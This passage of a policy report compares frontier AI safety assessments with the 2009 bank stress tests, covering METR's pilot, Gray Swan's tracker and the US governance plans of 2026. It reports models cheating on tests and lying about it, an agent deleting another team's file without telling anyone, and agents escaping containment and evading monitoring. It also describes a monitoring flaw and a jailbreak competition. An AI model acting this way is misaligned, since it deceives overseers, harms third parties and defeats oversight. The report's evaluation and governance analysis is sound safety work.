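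### Joint tests by government institutes

Government testers have no product to promote, but they too can reach different answers about the same model. In December 2024 the AI safety institutes of the United States and the United Kingdom published a joint pre-release assessment of OpenAI's o1. On the American institute's forty public hacking challenges, o1 solved 45 percent and the best comparison model solved 35 percent. The British institute used a different set of challenges, some of them private. On the "apprentice" tasks in that set, o1 solved 36 percent and another model solved 46 percent. Both results may well be right, because the tasks were different.

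An international network of such institutes then tried to find out how much test results depend on the tester. Its members ran the same tasks on the same model and compared their results. In late 2024 they held the first trial, using Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, and found that apparently minor differences in method affected the results. In July 2025 institutes from several countries and the European Commission reported on a third exercise, this time on AI agents, which carry out tasks in several steps using tools such as a web browser. One part covered fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and another covered hacking. The institutes said their aim was to improve testing methods, not to rank models.

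In these exercises, different institutes run the same task on the same model. This is useful groundwork, because comparing developers' figures requires knowing how much two competent testers would differ on the same model. But the first trial used a model whose parameters anyone could download, which made it easy to share between countries. The trial could not show how institutes would pool confidential access to a company's unreleased system.

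The American institute, renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025, also compared several developers on its own. In September 2025 it published results for three models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and four from OpenAI and Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. One team ran the same tests on all seven models, which makes this the nearest AI equivalent of the 2009 cross-firm review. The Chinese models did worse in most areas, especially hacking and software engineering. CAISI could inspect DeepSeek's models freely because DeepSeek had published them, but it had no comparable access to the internal workings of any of the three companies. CAISI is also part of the US Commerce Department, which wants American AI to sell abroad, so readers may reasonably want another country's institute to repeat the comparison.

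### Keeping the test fixed while the models change

The UK AI Security Institute has built simulated company networks and tests whether successive models can break into them. Its December 2026 report, *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, found that both models took over the hardest of these networks without human help in every run they completed. OpenAI's earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never taken over that network. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to beat the institute's smaller, weakly defended network only in April of that year.

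Because the network is the same each time, the difference between "never" and "always" is much easier to interpret than the difference between scores from two system cards. However, the institute switched off the models' safeguards, and nobody was defending the network. A mistake in the set-up also gave the models more initial access than the institute had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol did not have the same extra access, part of the improvement came from the mistake. Once two models succeed every time, the network can separate them only by cost or speed. The institute will then need a harder network, and the results of old and new models will no longer be comparable.

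Testers using a fixed test also need to read the logs. In July 2026 the institute checked five leading models for cheating on hacking tasks. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked, according to *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026). A tester who looked only at the final score would count a stolen answer as evidence of hacking ability.

Gray Swan, an AI security startup, covers many more models. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public website launched in December 2026, has 17 benchmarks and reports on 78 models. The company's own researchers write the tests, run them on each new release and publish the results. One benchmark measures reward hacking, which means getting a high score by a trick instead of doing the job. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes how it works. Agents face 25 scenarios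 in 11 simulated environments, and the testers repeat each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared file store deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

| Model | Developer | Runs with cheating, percent |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1 |
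| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0 |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6 |
| Grok 4.7 | SpaceXAI | 50.9 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8 |

These figures are far easier to compare than anything in the system cards because one team ran the same tests on every model and scored them the same way. They also show why it is risky to treat a model's result as its company's result. Google's figure is 8.0 or 62.8 percent depending on the model, a wider gap than the one between most companies.

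Coverage is also uneven. By early December, 54 models had taken the tests of safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, but only 20 had taken the cheating test. GPT-6.2 Astra had 16 results and Gemini 4 Neon had 8, so an overall ranking would compare models on different sets of tests.

In a public competition in November, Gray Swan also invited people to break the safeguards of 26 models without telling them which model they were attacking. About 4,500 people made 5.7 million attempts, of which 2.8 percent succeeded. The rate for the most resistant model on the published ranking was 0.3 percent. If attempts were independent, someone who made a thousand against that model would have about a 95 percent chance of succeeding at least once.

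Gray Swan keeps its test questions private so that developers cannot train their models on them, but this also prevents outsiders from checking whether the questions are fair to every model. The Federal Reserve faces the same choice with its loss models. The case for secrecy is stronger for Gray Swan because no legal requirement depends on its score. The tracker measures released models, so it does not show what models a company is running internally, how closely the company monitors those models, or what went wrong before a release.

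### Grading companies from the outside

The AI Safety Index, from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, grades whole companies. For the December 2025 edition, the institute collected evidence on 35 indicators for eight developers, in areas such as risk assessment, governance and plans for controlling much more capable systems. A panel of eight outside experts then graded the companies. Anthropic and OpenAI received a C+, Google DeepMind a C, and Meta, xAI and three Chinese developers grades around D.

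The index uses the same questions and graders for every company. It also covers things that no test of a model can, such as whether a company protects employees who report problems. But the evidence came mostly from public documents, supplemented by an optional questionnaire. A company can therefore earn a better grade by publishing more about itself, without becoming any safer, and a careful but secretive one will do badly. Rewarding openness may be good in itself, but it means the grade mixes openness with safety. Investors in 2009 needed supervisors to separate the same two qualities in banks, since a bank that disclosed little might still have been sound.

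### METR's pilot inside four companies

In early 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the abilities and risks of advanced AI models, tried to use more than public information in its assessment. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI agreed to let it examine what their AI agents could do inside the companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) describes the process and the findings.

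METR assessed whether agents working inside a developer could start what it calls a rogue deployment, a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. Because this risk exists before a model goes on sale, METR assessed companies over a set period, from 16 February to 16 March, rather than waiting for a particular release. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) argues that periodic assessments are much more promising for this risk than the usual report on a single model at its launch. This is a good argument, since a company may use a powerful model internally for months before the public sees it.

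Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal model or models, including the raw chain of thought (the text in which a model works through a problem before it answers). Each also supplied confidential information about what the models could do, how staff used and monitored them, and how fast progress was.

METR sorted the evidence under three headings taken from criminal investigations, so it asked the same questions about every company. Under "means", it considered which harmful actions the agents were capable of. It used six benchmarks (four of them its own), eight open-ended challenges, and the companies' accounts of the work their agents were doing. In one benchmark, agents have to recreate a complex program without seeing its code, which would take a person weeks.

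"Motive" was about whether agents would attempt something harmful. METR collected real incidents in which agents had gone beyond their instructions or tried to hide what they had done. These came from public documents, its own tests, and private reports by the companies. It gave little weight to artificial scenarios designed to provoke bad behaviour, and counted the absence of some kinds of incident as evidence.

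For "opportunity", METR asked whether the companies' monitoring would catch and stop such an attempt. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* recounts that a METR researcher spent three weeks inside Anthropic testing its monitoring. An Anthropic employee had arranged that work separately from the pilot. METR included the findings but had nothing similar for the other three companies, so its evidence was deepest for Anthropic.

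METR then wrote a private report for each company. Each company decided which of its confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR used those facts and public information to write one report on the industry. METR sent the companies a draft a week before publication and made small corrections and additions in response, but it did not ask for their approval, and they had no right to block the report. Under some earlier agreements METR had needed the companies' approval to publish, so this arrangement gave it more independence.

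The report came out on 19 May. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start a small rogue deployment, but not the means to make it hard to shut down, and that this would probably change as models improved.

### What the pilot left to the companies

METR says it did not design the pilot to hold companies firmly to account. A company could withdraw at any point until it had approved its confidential facts for publication, and METR would not announce the withdrawal. This could bias the results. If six companies joined an assessment and the two with the worst findings withdrew, the public would see a report on four companies that made the industry look better than it is. A German lender also withdrew from Europe's 2011 stress test, but investors knew about it.

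The May 2026 report covers four companies, but METR's website lists those four and Amazon as partners in its risk assessment pilots. There may be an ordinary explanation, such as a separate project, but an outsider has no way to tell.

Companies could also have any confidential information about themselves removed or made anonymous. METR noted a removal in the report only if it thought the missing facts were highly relevant to its conclusions about risk, a judgement it admits was subjective. The report states that, apart from the cases it notes, nothing important to the conclusions is missing. But some interesting details that supported its main claims were removed without any note.

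Most important for comparing developers, METR tried not to invite obvious comparisons between the companies' abilities or safety. It depends on good relations with them, and it acknowledges that this affected the pilot's design and some smaller decisions, such as which removals to challenge. It sometimes left out unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant to the conclusions. One reader commented on the summary that the evaluator in such an arrangement needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation, which seems right as long as taking part is voluntary. The companies also give METR free access to their models and computing credits for its other research.

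The pilot therefore collected information on common terms but did not publish it that way. Readers learn something about four large developers as a group but cannot tell which had the weakest monitoring. An investor in May 2009 would have been in a similar position if told only that the nineteen banks were together short by $75 billion.

| | Bank stress test, 2009 | METR's pilot, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
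| Who took part | All nineteen banks above $100 billion of assets | Four developers that agreed to |
| Leaving early | No | Yes, without any announcement |
| Common basis | Two scenarios, one template, indicative loss rates | One set of questions and shared tests |
| Who checked | More than 150 people from three agencies | One nonprofit |
| Firms' control over publication | Could dispute figures, not block them | Approved confidential facts, could not block the report |
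| Published for each firm | Losses by type and the capital buffer | No separate verdict |
| Consequence of a bad result | Six months to raise capital | None set in advance |

Both exercises shared some weaknesses. The supervisors of 2009 relied on the banks' own records of their loans, and METR relied in part on what companies told it, for example that they had not deliberately trained their models' reasoning to look readable. Neither published enough for an outsider to redo the work. In an update for its supporters, METR called its report the most rigorous independent assessment so far of catastrophic risks from AI development. METR was judging its own work, but none of the other assessments described here used both unreleased models and confidential information from four developers.

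METR wants future assessments, its own or others', to have clearer rules on what companies must disclose. Plans put forward in 2026 would create a permanent testing body. METR itself tentatively planned to repeat the exercise in late 2026, but no second report had appeared by 5 December. The work may still have been under way, since the first report came out two months after the assessment period ended. If METR kept the pilot's terms, a company could also have joined the second round and withdrawn without the public finding out.

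## Who would run a common AI assessment: the plans of 2026

In 2009 a bank could not decline the stress test. The Federal Reserve, the OCC and the FDIC could send examiners into the banks they supervised and demand records, and a bank that resisted faced legal orders and fines. METR's pilot, by contrast, covered only companies that had agreed to take part. During 2026 the US government, the AI companies and several outside groups proposed more permanent arrangements, but as of early December no US law required developers to submit models for outside testing.

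### The June order and the August framework

On 2 June 2026 President Donald Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). It gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the cybersecurity agency CISA 60 days to develop a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and to design a voluntary testing framework with developers. A model that passes a threshold on the benchmark becomes a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify, after consulting other officials. The developer of a covered model can then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners. The order expressly does not authorise compulsory licensing or approval before release.

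On 3 August, a White House official said that the framework was complete and that talks on the next steps had begun (Stanciuc, 2026, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*). The government did not publish the framework's text or measures at the time. Secret tests, like Gray Swan's private questions, are harder to train for, but outsiders cannot tell whether two developers' models face equally hard ones. The benchmark covers only hacking, not biological weapons or the risk of agents acting without permission, which METR had examined.

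The Federation of American Scientists (2026), in *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety*, objects that the NSA's director both sets the standard and decides which models meet it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes. It wants federally funded research centers, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to assess the models first and federal agencies to keep the final decision. These centers have secure facilities and take no money from the developers they would assess. But they depend on Defense Department contracts, so they would be better at catching technical errors than at challenging the department's priorities.

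CAISI, the institute that had compared DeepSeek's models with American ones, has only a small role in this plan. The order lists its parent agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, as one of several bodies to consult. CAISI cannot compel a company to hand over an unreleased model, and it tests such models only by agreement.

The government had more power in practice than the order implies. In June it used export controls to stop foreign nationals from using Anthropic's best models, and the company temporarily disabled two of them, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026), a reprint of a Bloomberg report. OpenAI made significant changes to its latest Sol model at the government's request before releasing it. Both companies called the government's moves excessive. Export controls can delay a release, but they do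 not require anyone to measure rival models in the same way, and companies could not predict when officials would use them.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a more regular way to compel assessments that June. As Coin Insider describes it, outside auditors would have to examine every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power. They would look at hacking, biological weapons, loss of control and automated AI research. Amodei compared models to airplanes, which must pass technical tests before their makers can sell them.

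### Hassabis's proposal and the Treasury plan

In July the discussion turned to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates American brokerage firms. The firms fund it, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a government agency, oversees it. The law generally requires firms that deal with the public to belong to FINRA, which can fine or expel them.

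Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, published his plan for an AI equivalent, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on 14 July. He suggested a standards body with federal oversight, funded mostly by industry, with a board that included independent experts and representatives of open-source developers. The body would work with federal agencies and the national laboratories to test models for hacking, biological threats, deception and attempts to get around safeguards. Developers would at first share their most advanced models voluntarily, up to 30 days before release. Once the tests had proved reliable, a model would have to pass them before anyone could offer it in the United States.

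The body would at first write its tests in consultation with the developers, then build up private tests that nobody could train for. It would revise its tests perhaps every quarter. It could even coordinate a slowdown in development if the danger were serious enough.

The rules would apply to any model above certain benchmark scores, regardless of its country of origin or whether its developer published it for download. Less capable models would be exempt, which spares start-ups and universities. But a benchmark score is a less reliable threshold than the $100 billion of assets used in 2009. GPT-6.2 Astra, for instance, would fall below a threshold of 80 percent on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness and exceed it with the adapted one, so the body would have to specify the test set-up as well as the score.

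Hassabis hoped to have the body working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft chief executive Satya Nadella and Block chief executive Jack Dorsey among the supporters. OpenAI's Sam Altman and SpaceX's Elon Musk, who rarely agree, also praised the plan. Axios' *AI godfathers converge on regulations* (2026) reported that officials were by then privately admitting that a completely hands-off approach would not work.

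The Treasury was working on a similar plan. Bloomberg's sources described an independent agency that would report to the SEC and set standards with help from technology companies and Wall Street firms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had helped to develop the plan, and the White House chief of staff was reviewing it. The sources could not say what the agency would test, who would pay for it or what the SEC would do. The SEC's main job is to protect investors, so it would have had to rely on others for nearly all the technical knowledge.

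The administration then circulated a draft order for a self-regulatory body, but it went no further, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Executive Order for New AI Regulator Stalls*. By 28 August, *US still pinning down AI approach* (Hess, 2026) had also reported that progress had stalled. Li Jia's *谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织*, published on the Chinese site Wallstreetcn, summarises later reporting by The Information and gives one explanation. According to this summary, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta and Jensen Huang of Nvidia had publicly opposed new controls, and the White House told Google, Anthropic and OpenAI to agree on standards among themselves before the government did more.

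### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

The three companies took that advice. OpenAI confirmed on 15 September that it was working with Anthropic and Google on a standards body based on Hassabis's idea, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the companies planned to go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch the body by the end of 2026 or early in 2027. Its tentative name was the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The companies had not announced a launch by early December.

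The Authority would set standards for outside testing before release and for reporting accidents and security breaches. It would also certify auditors and spell out how developers should carry out their existing safety promises. A common incident report would be useful even without common tests, because each company now decides for itself what counts as an incident.

The working group had not decided whether the Authority should test models itself. Li reports that some members doubted CAISI had the resources for increasingly complicated tests and wanted to add tests to CAISI's, but they had not settled who would do what. Stan (2026), in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*, notes that nobody had set out the Authority's enforcement powers either. The Authority would be organized like FINRA, which brokers must join by law, but no law would require AI developers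 to join the Authority.

Membership was also undecided. The planners did not expect to assess Meta or many developers of open models in the first round, but might do so later if those models became capable enough. The Authority would set that threshold, so a company could become subject to rules that its competitors had written. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, had already accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts that AI needs rules but objects to who writes them. Cohere competes with these companies, but that doesn't make his worry unreasonable.

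The candidates for senior posts show how few people have the relevant experience. The group considered Beth Barnes, METR's founder, and Paul Christiano as scientific advisers. Christiano sits on the board of OpenAI's foundation and also advises CAISI, so he could have had ties to a tested company, a government tester and the industry's standards body. The group had not yet contacted some of the candidates.

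### The September accord and its December deadlines

At the end of September, Trump and six companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026) in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The six were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, and they included the two companies whose chiefs had resisted a regulator. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering making the accord legally binding. A White House task force on AI adopted its charter in mid-October, according to Gold (2026) in *White House's AI task force gets to work*.

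The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed that by 31 December they will form an internal safety team, hire an outside auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). By the end of January they are to have minimum internal standards in place and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee. The pledges remain voluntary, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing.

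The accord is the most advanced of the American plans, but it is poorly suited to comparison. Each company hires its own auditor, so six auditors could use six methods, and there is no equivalent of the 2009 cross-firm review. The five commitments also don't include publishing the auditors' findings. The accord could make each company more careful and still leave outsiders unable to tell which had the weakest controls.

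### Bills in Congress and Microsoft's proposal

Only legislation could give an American tester lasting powers like those of the bank supervisors. In September 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act. It would require developers of the most advanced models to join a Department of Energy testing program and fine those that refused at least $1 million a day. In November 2026 Representative Lori Trahan released a new version of the FRONTIER Act. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that it would set national minimum rules and add a category of catastrophic risk from AI that improves itself. Bills that have not passed lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors would have to start again. California also unveiled proposals in November, including emergency shutdowns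 and independent monitors inside the companies.

Microsoft, which did not sign the September accord, called in December for compulsory government testing of the most advanced models before release. Its *AI Safety Can't Wait* (2026) proposes three layers of checks: the developer's own tests, assessment by qualified outsiders, and government tests for the most serious risks. Governments would build on industry's methods but keep the final say on requirements and important decisions. Legislation would specify in advance how governments could respond to a dangerous result, from asking for more information to restricting access to computing power. Microsoft wants countries to agree on compatible test specifications and run joint exercises, so that one government can rely on another's results.

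The proposal goes well beyond the industry's own plan. It would at first apply mainly to Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, which make the most capable models. Microsoft competes with all three, but it also has a large stake in OpenAI, so it would bear some of the cost of a delayed OpenAI release.

### What the EU and the UK can require

The European Union already has powers that the American plans lack. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand documents, evaluate a model or have independent experts do so, and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. The Act's duties apply to models offered in the EU, so they may not cover a model that an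 American company uses only internally. The British government's AI Security Institute has done some of the most informative testing so far, but it relies on developers to give it access voluntarily. In September a parliamentary committee called for a British AI bill. Business Quarter reported in December that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come first.

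### Agency, industry body or nonprofit

A government agency can protect classified findings and, if the legislature agrees, compel access. Voters can also remove the politicians who direct it. Austin (2026) complains in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that a few executives and officials are otherwise settling these matters in private. The practical obstacle is capacity, because if six developers each released four advanced models a year and testers had each model for 30 days, they would be working on about two models at once all year. The bank supervisors had more than 150 people for a single exercise. Industry can also influence a public agency, as the fate of the draft order shows.

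An industry body could hire people and buy computing power much faster, but it might go easy on the companies that fund it. In *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*, Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy compare this risk with that of the credit-rating agencies before 2008, which took fees from the sellers of the securities they rated. Industry funding need not make an examiner lenient if the companies paying cannot choose the examiner. The OCC is funded by fees from the banks it supervises, yet it took part in the 2009 stress tests, which embarrassed several of them. The Office of Thrift Supervision was also funded by fees, but it attracted lenders that wanted a gentler supervisor, including the mortgage lender Countrywide in 2007. Congress abolished it after the crisis.

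Nguyen and colleagues propose that money from outside the industry pay for defining what "safe" and "tested" mean, and that developers pay for shared testing tools, which every evaluator could use so that results would be comparable. Research institutes and public-interest groups would then carry out the evaluations. This division makes sense because a small favour to one company would be hardest to notice in the definitions. But Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that no institution has yet evaluated advanced models on this scale. Any organisation with early access to every company's models would also be a prime target for foreign spies.

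A nonprofit such as METR has no models to sell and does not answer to a minister. But it depends on companies for access, which they currently grant at their own discretion, one release at a time and under confidentiality agreements. The three authors suggest multi-year contracts that tie funding to access, including access to models used only internally, so that a developer could not quietly withdraw either. This would protect an assessor during the contract, though a company unhappy with the findings could still decline to renew it.

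### OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers

Formal access is of limited use if employees are afraid to talk. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press, the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. OpenAI said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

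The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak said the company had objected to how Korbak communicated with METR, and Korbak's reply was that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared OpenAI's messages about the dismissals had discouraged staff from disagreeing openly about safety.

Outsiders cannot judge between these accounts without knowing what information the researchers passed on and what their instructions allowed. An employee whose job includes talking to an assessor can still reveal something the company has good reason to protect. But even if OpenAI is right about all three, colleagues who are unsure what they may share will probably tell assessors less.

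The law is clearer for bank employees. Since 1989 federal law has barred insured banks from dismissing someone for giving a federal banking agency information about a possible violation of the law. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, gives AI safety staff comparable protection when they report a catastrophic danger to the state attorney general, federal authorities or certain colleagues. It does not cover reports to private assessors such as METR, so an employee would be safer taking the same concern to a government tester.

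## Which features could carry over to AI capability assessments

Whoever runs a common AI assessment must decide what each developer reports, who checks the reports and what happens after a bad result. In 2009, US bank supervisors settled the same questions for nineteen banks in about two months, and several people have looked to bank supervision for answers.

Judge wrote her study of stress tests for a Microsoft project on what AI testing could learn from eight other fields, including aviation, medicines and nuclear energy. Besides the public money behind the 2009 test, she points to its timing, which let supervisors base their scenario on hardships the economy was already suffering.

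Microsoft drew its own lessons for AI in the overview it published alongside Judge's study. It concluded that a test is useful if testers define exactly what they are measuring, follow standard methods and produce results that decision-makers can interpret. It also described bank stress testing as flexible, and said it may serve more to "generate actionable insights about risk" than to trigger enforcement. That description does not fit 2009 well, since ten banks had to find $75 billion within six months because of their results. An AI company has an obvious reason to prefer tests that only inform, although Microsoft has since called for compulsory government tests.

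Two other proposals borrow from bank supervision in general. Mehta (2026), in *Macro-Prudential AI Governance*, adapts the capital rules that regulators wrote after the crisis. *The Frontier Scenario*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, is a fictional story about an AI developer with federal examiners in its offices, like those the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. Whether the specific tools of spring 2009 would work on AI developers is largely a matter of inference.

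### A one-page form for a hacking test

The template is the easiest feature to copy, because developers can fill one in before anyone agrees on how AI might cause harm. They only have to state the conditions under which they got each result.

Suppose an assessor asks two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, to run their models on the same 100 hacking tasks and fill in this form.

| | Alder | Birch |
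|---|---|---|
| Model version | Internal, 3 March | Released, 20 March |
| Safeguards | Off | On |
| Tools | Command line, web search | Command line, web search |
| Attempts per task | 10 | 1 |
| Computing budget per task | $250 | $25 |
| Tasks solved | 70 | 38 |
| Margin of error | ±9 | ±10 |
| Tasks refused | 0 | 27 |
| Private evidence for the assessor | Logs of every attempt | Logs, and a copy without safeguards |
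| Dangerous abilities not covered above | None reported | None reported |

Alder's model scores nearly twice as high as Birch's on hacking, partly because Alder counted a task as solved if any of ten attempts worked. When the assessor counts only first attempts, Alder's score falls to 44. The assessor then runs the copy of Birch's model without safeguards, which refuses nothing and solves 52 tasks. Finally, the assessor reads the logs and removes every success in which a model had found a published solution online.

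| Tasks solved out of 100 | Alder | Birch |
|---|---|---|
| As reported | 70 | 38 |
| First attempts only | 44 | 38 |
| Safeguards off for both | 44 | 52 |
| Without copied solutions | 39 | 50 |

The ranking has reversed, but the test is too small to settle it. For a success rate *p* on *n* tasks, the usual 95 percent margin of error is

1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

or about 10 points for each model here. The margin on the gap between them is about 14 points if their errors are independent, and the gap is only 11. With 400 tasks the margin would shrink to about 7 points, and the same gap would be convincing.

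A good form would ask every developer for results under several fixed conditions, because one attempt without safeguards doesn't suit every purpose. A patient attacker would try ten times, and the public also wants to know what an ordinary user could get from the released product. The last row copies the 2009 rule that a bank had to report any large risk the template did not cover.

In 2009, supervisors could take most of their categories from reports that banks already filed, whereas AI developers would start with almost nothing. Their categories would also go out of date quickly. Mehta proposes reviewing a common reporting form at least once a year, with a faster procedure for new kinds of danger. Every revision makes it harder to compare results from year to year, so assessors would benefit from keeping some categories unchanged and running old and new tests side by side for a while.

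### A shared threat case

Each bank in the 2009 stress tests estimated how the same hypothetical recession would affect its business. An AI assessor could likewise give every developer the same threat scenario, such as a criminal with basic programming skills, $10,000 and two weeks trying to break into a regional hospital's network. Each developer would estimate how far that person could get using its model, with and without its safeguards.

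To assess dangers inside the companies, assessors could start from a past event, as Judge says the supervisors did. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally broke out of their closed environment, evaded the company's monitoring and compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes this incident and similar, smaller ones at Anthropic and Meta. An assessor could ask every developer whether its own containment would have stopped those models, how long staff would have taken to notice, and what they could have shut down.

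But the Federal Reserve also estimated rough odds for the 2009 scenario from forecasters' past errors. Supervisors could use data on millions of borrowers to estimate credit card losses at 10.3 percent unemployment. Nobody has comparable records of AI-assisted attacks, so a developer's answer about the hospital would be little more than an informed opinion.

An assessor could improve on it with an experiment in which one group of volunteers attacks a copy of the hospital's network with the model's help and another group attacks it without the model. The difference in their success rates would measure how much the model helps. If 3 of 40 volunteers succeeded alone and 15 of 40 succeeded with the model, the success rate would have risen from 7.5 to 37.5 percent. Such trials are slow and expensive, so assessors could run only a few. Assessors would also need to keep some cases secret, because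 developers could prepare for a known case, as banks did when they bought hedges against the official recession.

### Specialists who compare companies, and assessors who stay

The joint teams of 2009 combined subject specialists with resident examiners, who were each stationed at one bank. Work on AI has so far developed the idea of resident examiners more than that of subject specialists.

Charnock and colleagues use "embedded assessment" to mean giving outsiders roughly an employee's access to a developer's systems, staff and documents, usually in its offices. They report that during the three weeks at Anthropic mentioned earlier, METR's researcher found that changing a single setting could make the company's software mislabel an AI agent's activity, so that the monitoring system would probably miss it. METR thought anyone without detailed knowledge of Anthropic's systems would be unlikely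 to spot this flaw.

After the Hugging Face incident, METR and the research group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI instead of the planned two. They still could not question the model involved or look directly at the relevant data on OpenAI's systems. There was so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded assessors.

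Charnock and colleagues want assessors stationed permanently at AI developers, because the developers' systems change too fast for occasional visits. They cite the OCC, which keeps examiners on site at banks with more than $500 billion of assets, and American nuclear regulators, who station at least two inspectors at each power plant. Leicht adds in *Send Them In* that some of the gravest dangers may come from decisions about how to train a model, made long before a product exists to test. Both arguments are persuasive, but an assessor based at only one company cannot tell whether its monitoring is better or worse than a rival's.

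The fictional developer in Americans for Responsible Innovation's story has both kinds of examiner. A team of ten to twelve works in its offices all year. Separate specialists from a national laboratory test each new model before the company may use it. Each specialist covers one kind of danger, such as hacking, at every developer. If a team of such specialists had existed in March 2026, it could have checked within weeks whether the other large developers' systems had the monitoring flaw found at Anthropic.

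Trade secrets are the main obstacle. Charnock and colleagues suggest that assessors work on company laptops, have their notes screened before they leave, and wait before taking a job with a competitor. These precautions suit a resident, but a specialist needs to compare notes from several competing companies. In 2009, the agencies could pool the banks' data because strict confidentiality rules already covered all their staff. A private assessor might instead leave the raw logs at each company and take away only the completed form. That would protect secrets, but specialists could then compare only what the form's designers had thought to ask about.

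Residents may also come to see things the company's way. Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work at the company should regularly review the residents' findings. Few organisations have the skills for this work, so every assessor stationed at one developer leaves fewer for the others.

### Tests that the assessor runs

The supervisory benchmark may carry over better than any other feature, at least for measuring what an AI model can do, although it would not show how much harm would follow. The supervisors of 2009 could not put a bank through a recession to see what happened, so they had to rely on models of borrowers. An assessor can run an AI model on the actual tasks, as many times as the budget allows. In the example, the corrections to Alder's and Birch's scores came from logs and a repeated test, not from a forecast.

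*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that auditors should choose their own measures, not merely check the ones a company has picked. It also proposes four levels of assurance, which show how much an auditor took on trust. The lowest corresponds to the best current practice. At the next level, auditors see more private information and examine the whole company. At the highest, they could rule out serious deception, but nobody yet knows how to do the work required for the top two levels. These labels would help readers compare developers. If one developer gets a good report at level 1 and another gets a mediocre one at level 2, the auditor may simply have looked harder at the second company.

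The assessor's results also depend on keeping the tasks secret. Before 2008, credit-rating agencies advised banks on how to structure mortgage securities to earn high ratings, then rated those securities. A developer that helps to write its own test could gain a similar advantage. Researchers are working on technical ways to prevent this. MINT Lab's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) describes an evaluation of one of Google's smaller models using a method that, according to Google DeepMind staff, hid the evaluator's questions from Google. The partners published the method but no score. An earlier demonstration, in 2024, used a small, outdated model and five rows of sample data in place of a confidential biology test. The method has yet to be shown to work on a leading model and a dangerous subject.

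Mehta adapts another idea from bank rules. Under the latest international standards, a bank that uses its own models cannot report risk-weighted assets below 72.5 percent of what a standard formula gives. If the formula gives $100 billion and the bank's model gives $60 billion, the bank must use $72.5 billion. Mehta suggests that AI developers disclose both their own risk scores and standardised ones, so that readers can see the gap. The Federal Reserve did not do this in 2009.

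An assessor also needs protection from the companies it assesses. Brundage and colleagues want standard contracts, so that developers cannot shop around for a lenient auditor, and a separate body to inspect the auditors. The banks tested in 2009 could not choose their examiners. The Federal Reserve, which led the test, covered its costs from its own income, so no one could easily punish it for a harsh result by cutting its budget.

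### Publishing results when the details are dangerous

Nobody could use a bank's published mortgage losses to rob it, but an AI assessor may discover something that an attacker could use.

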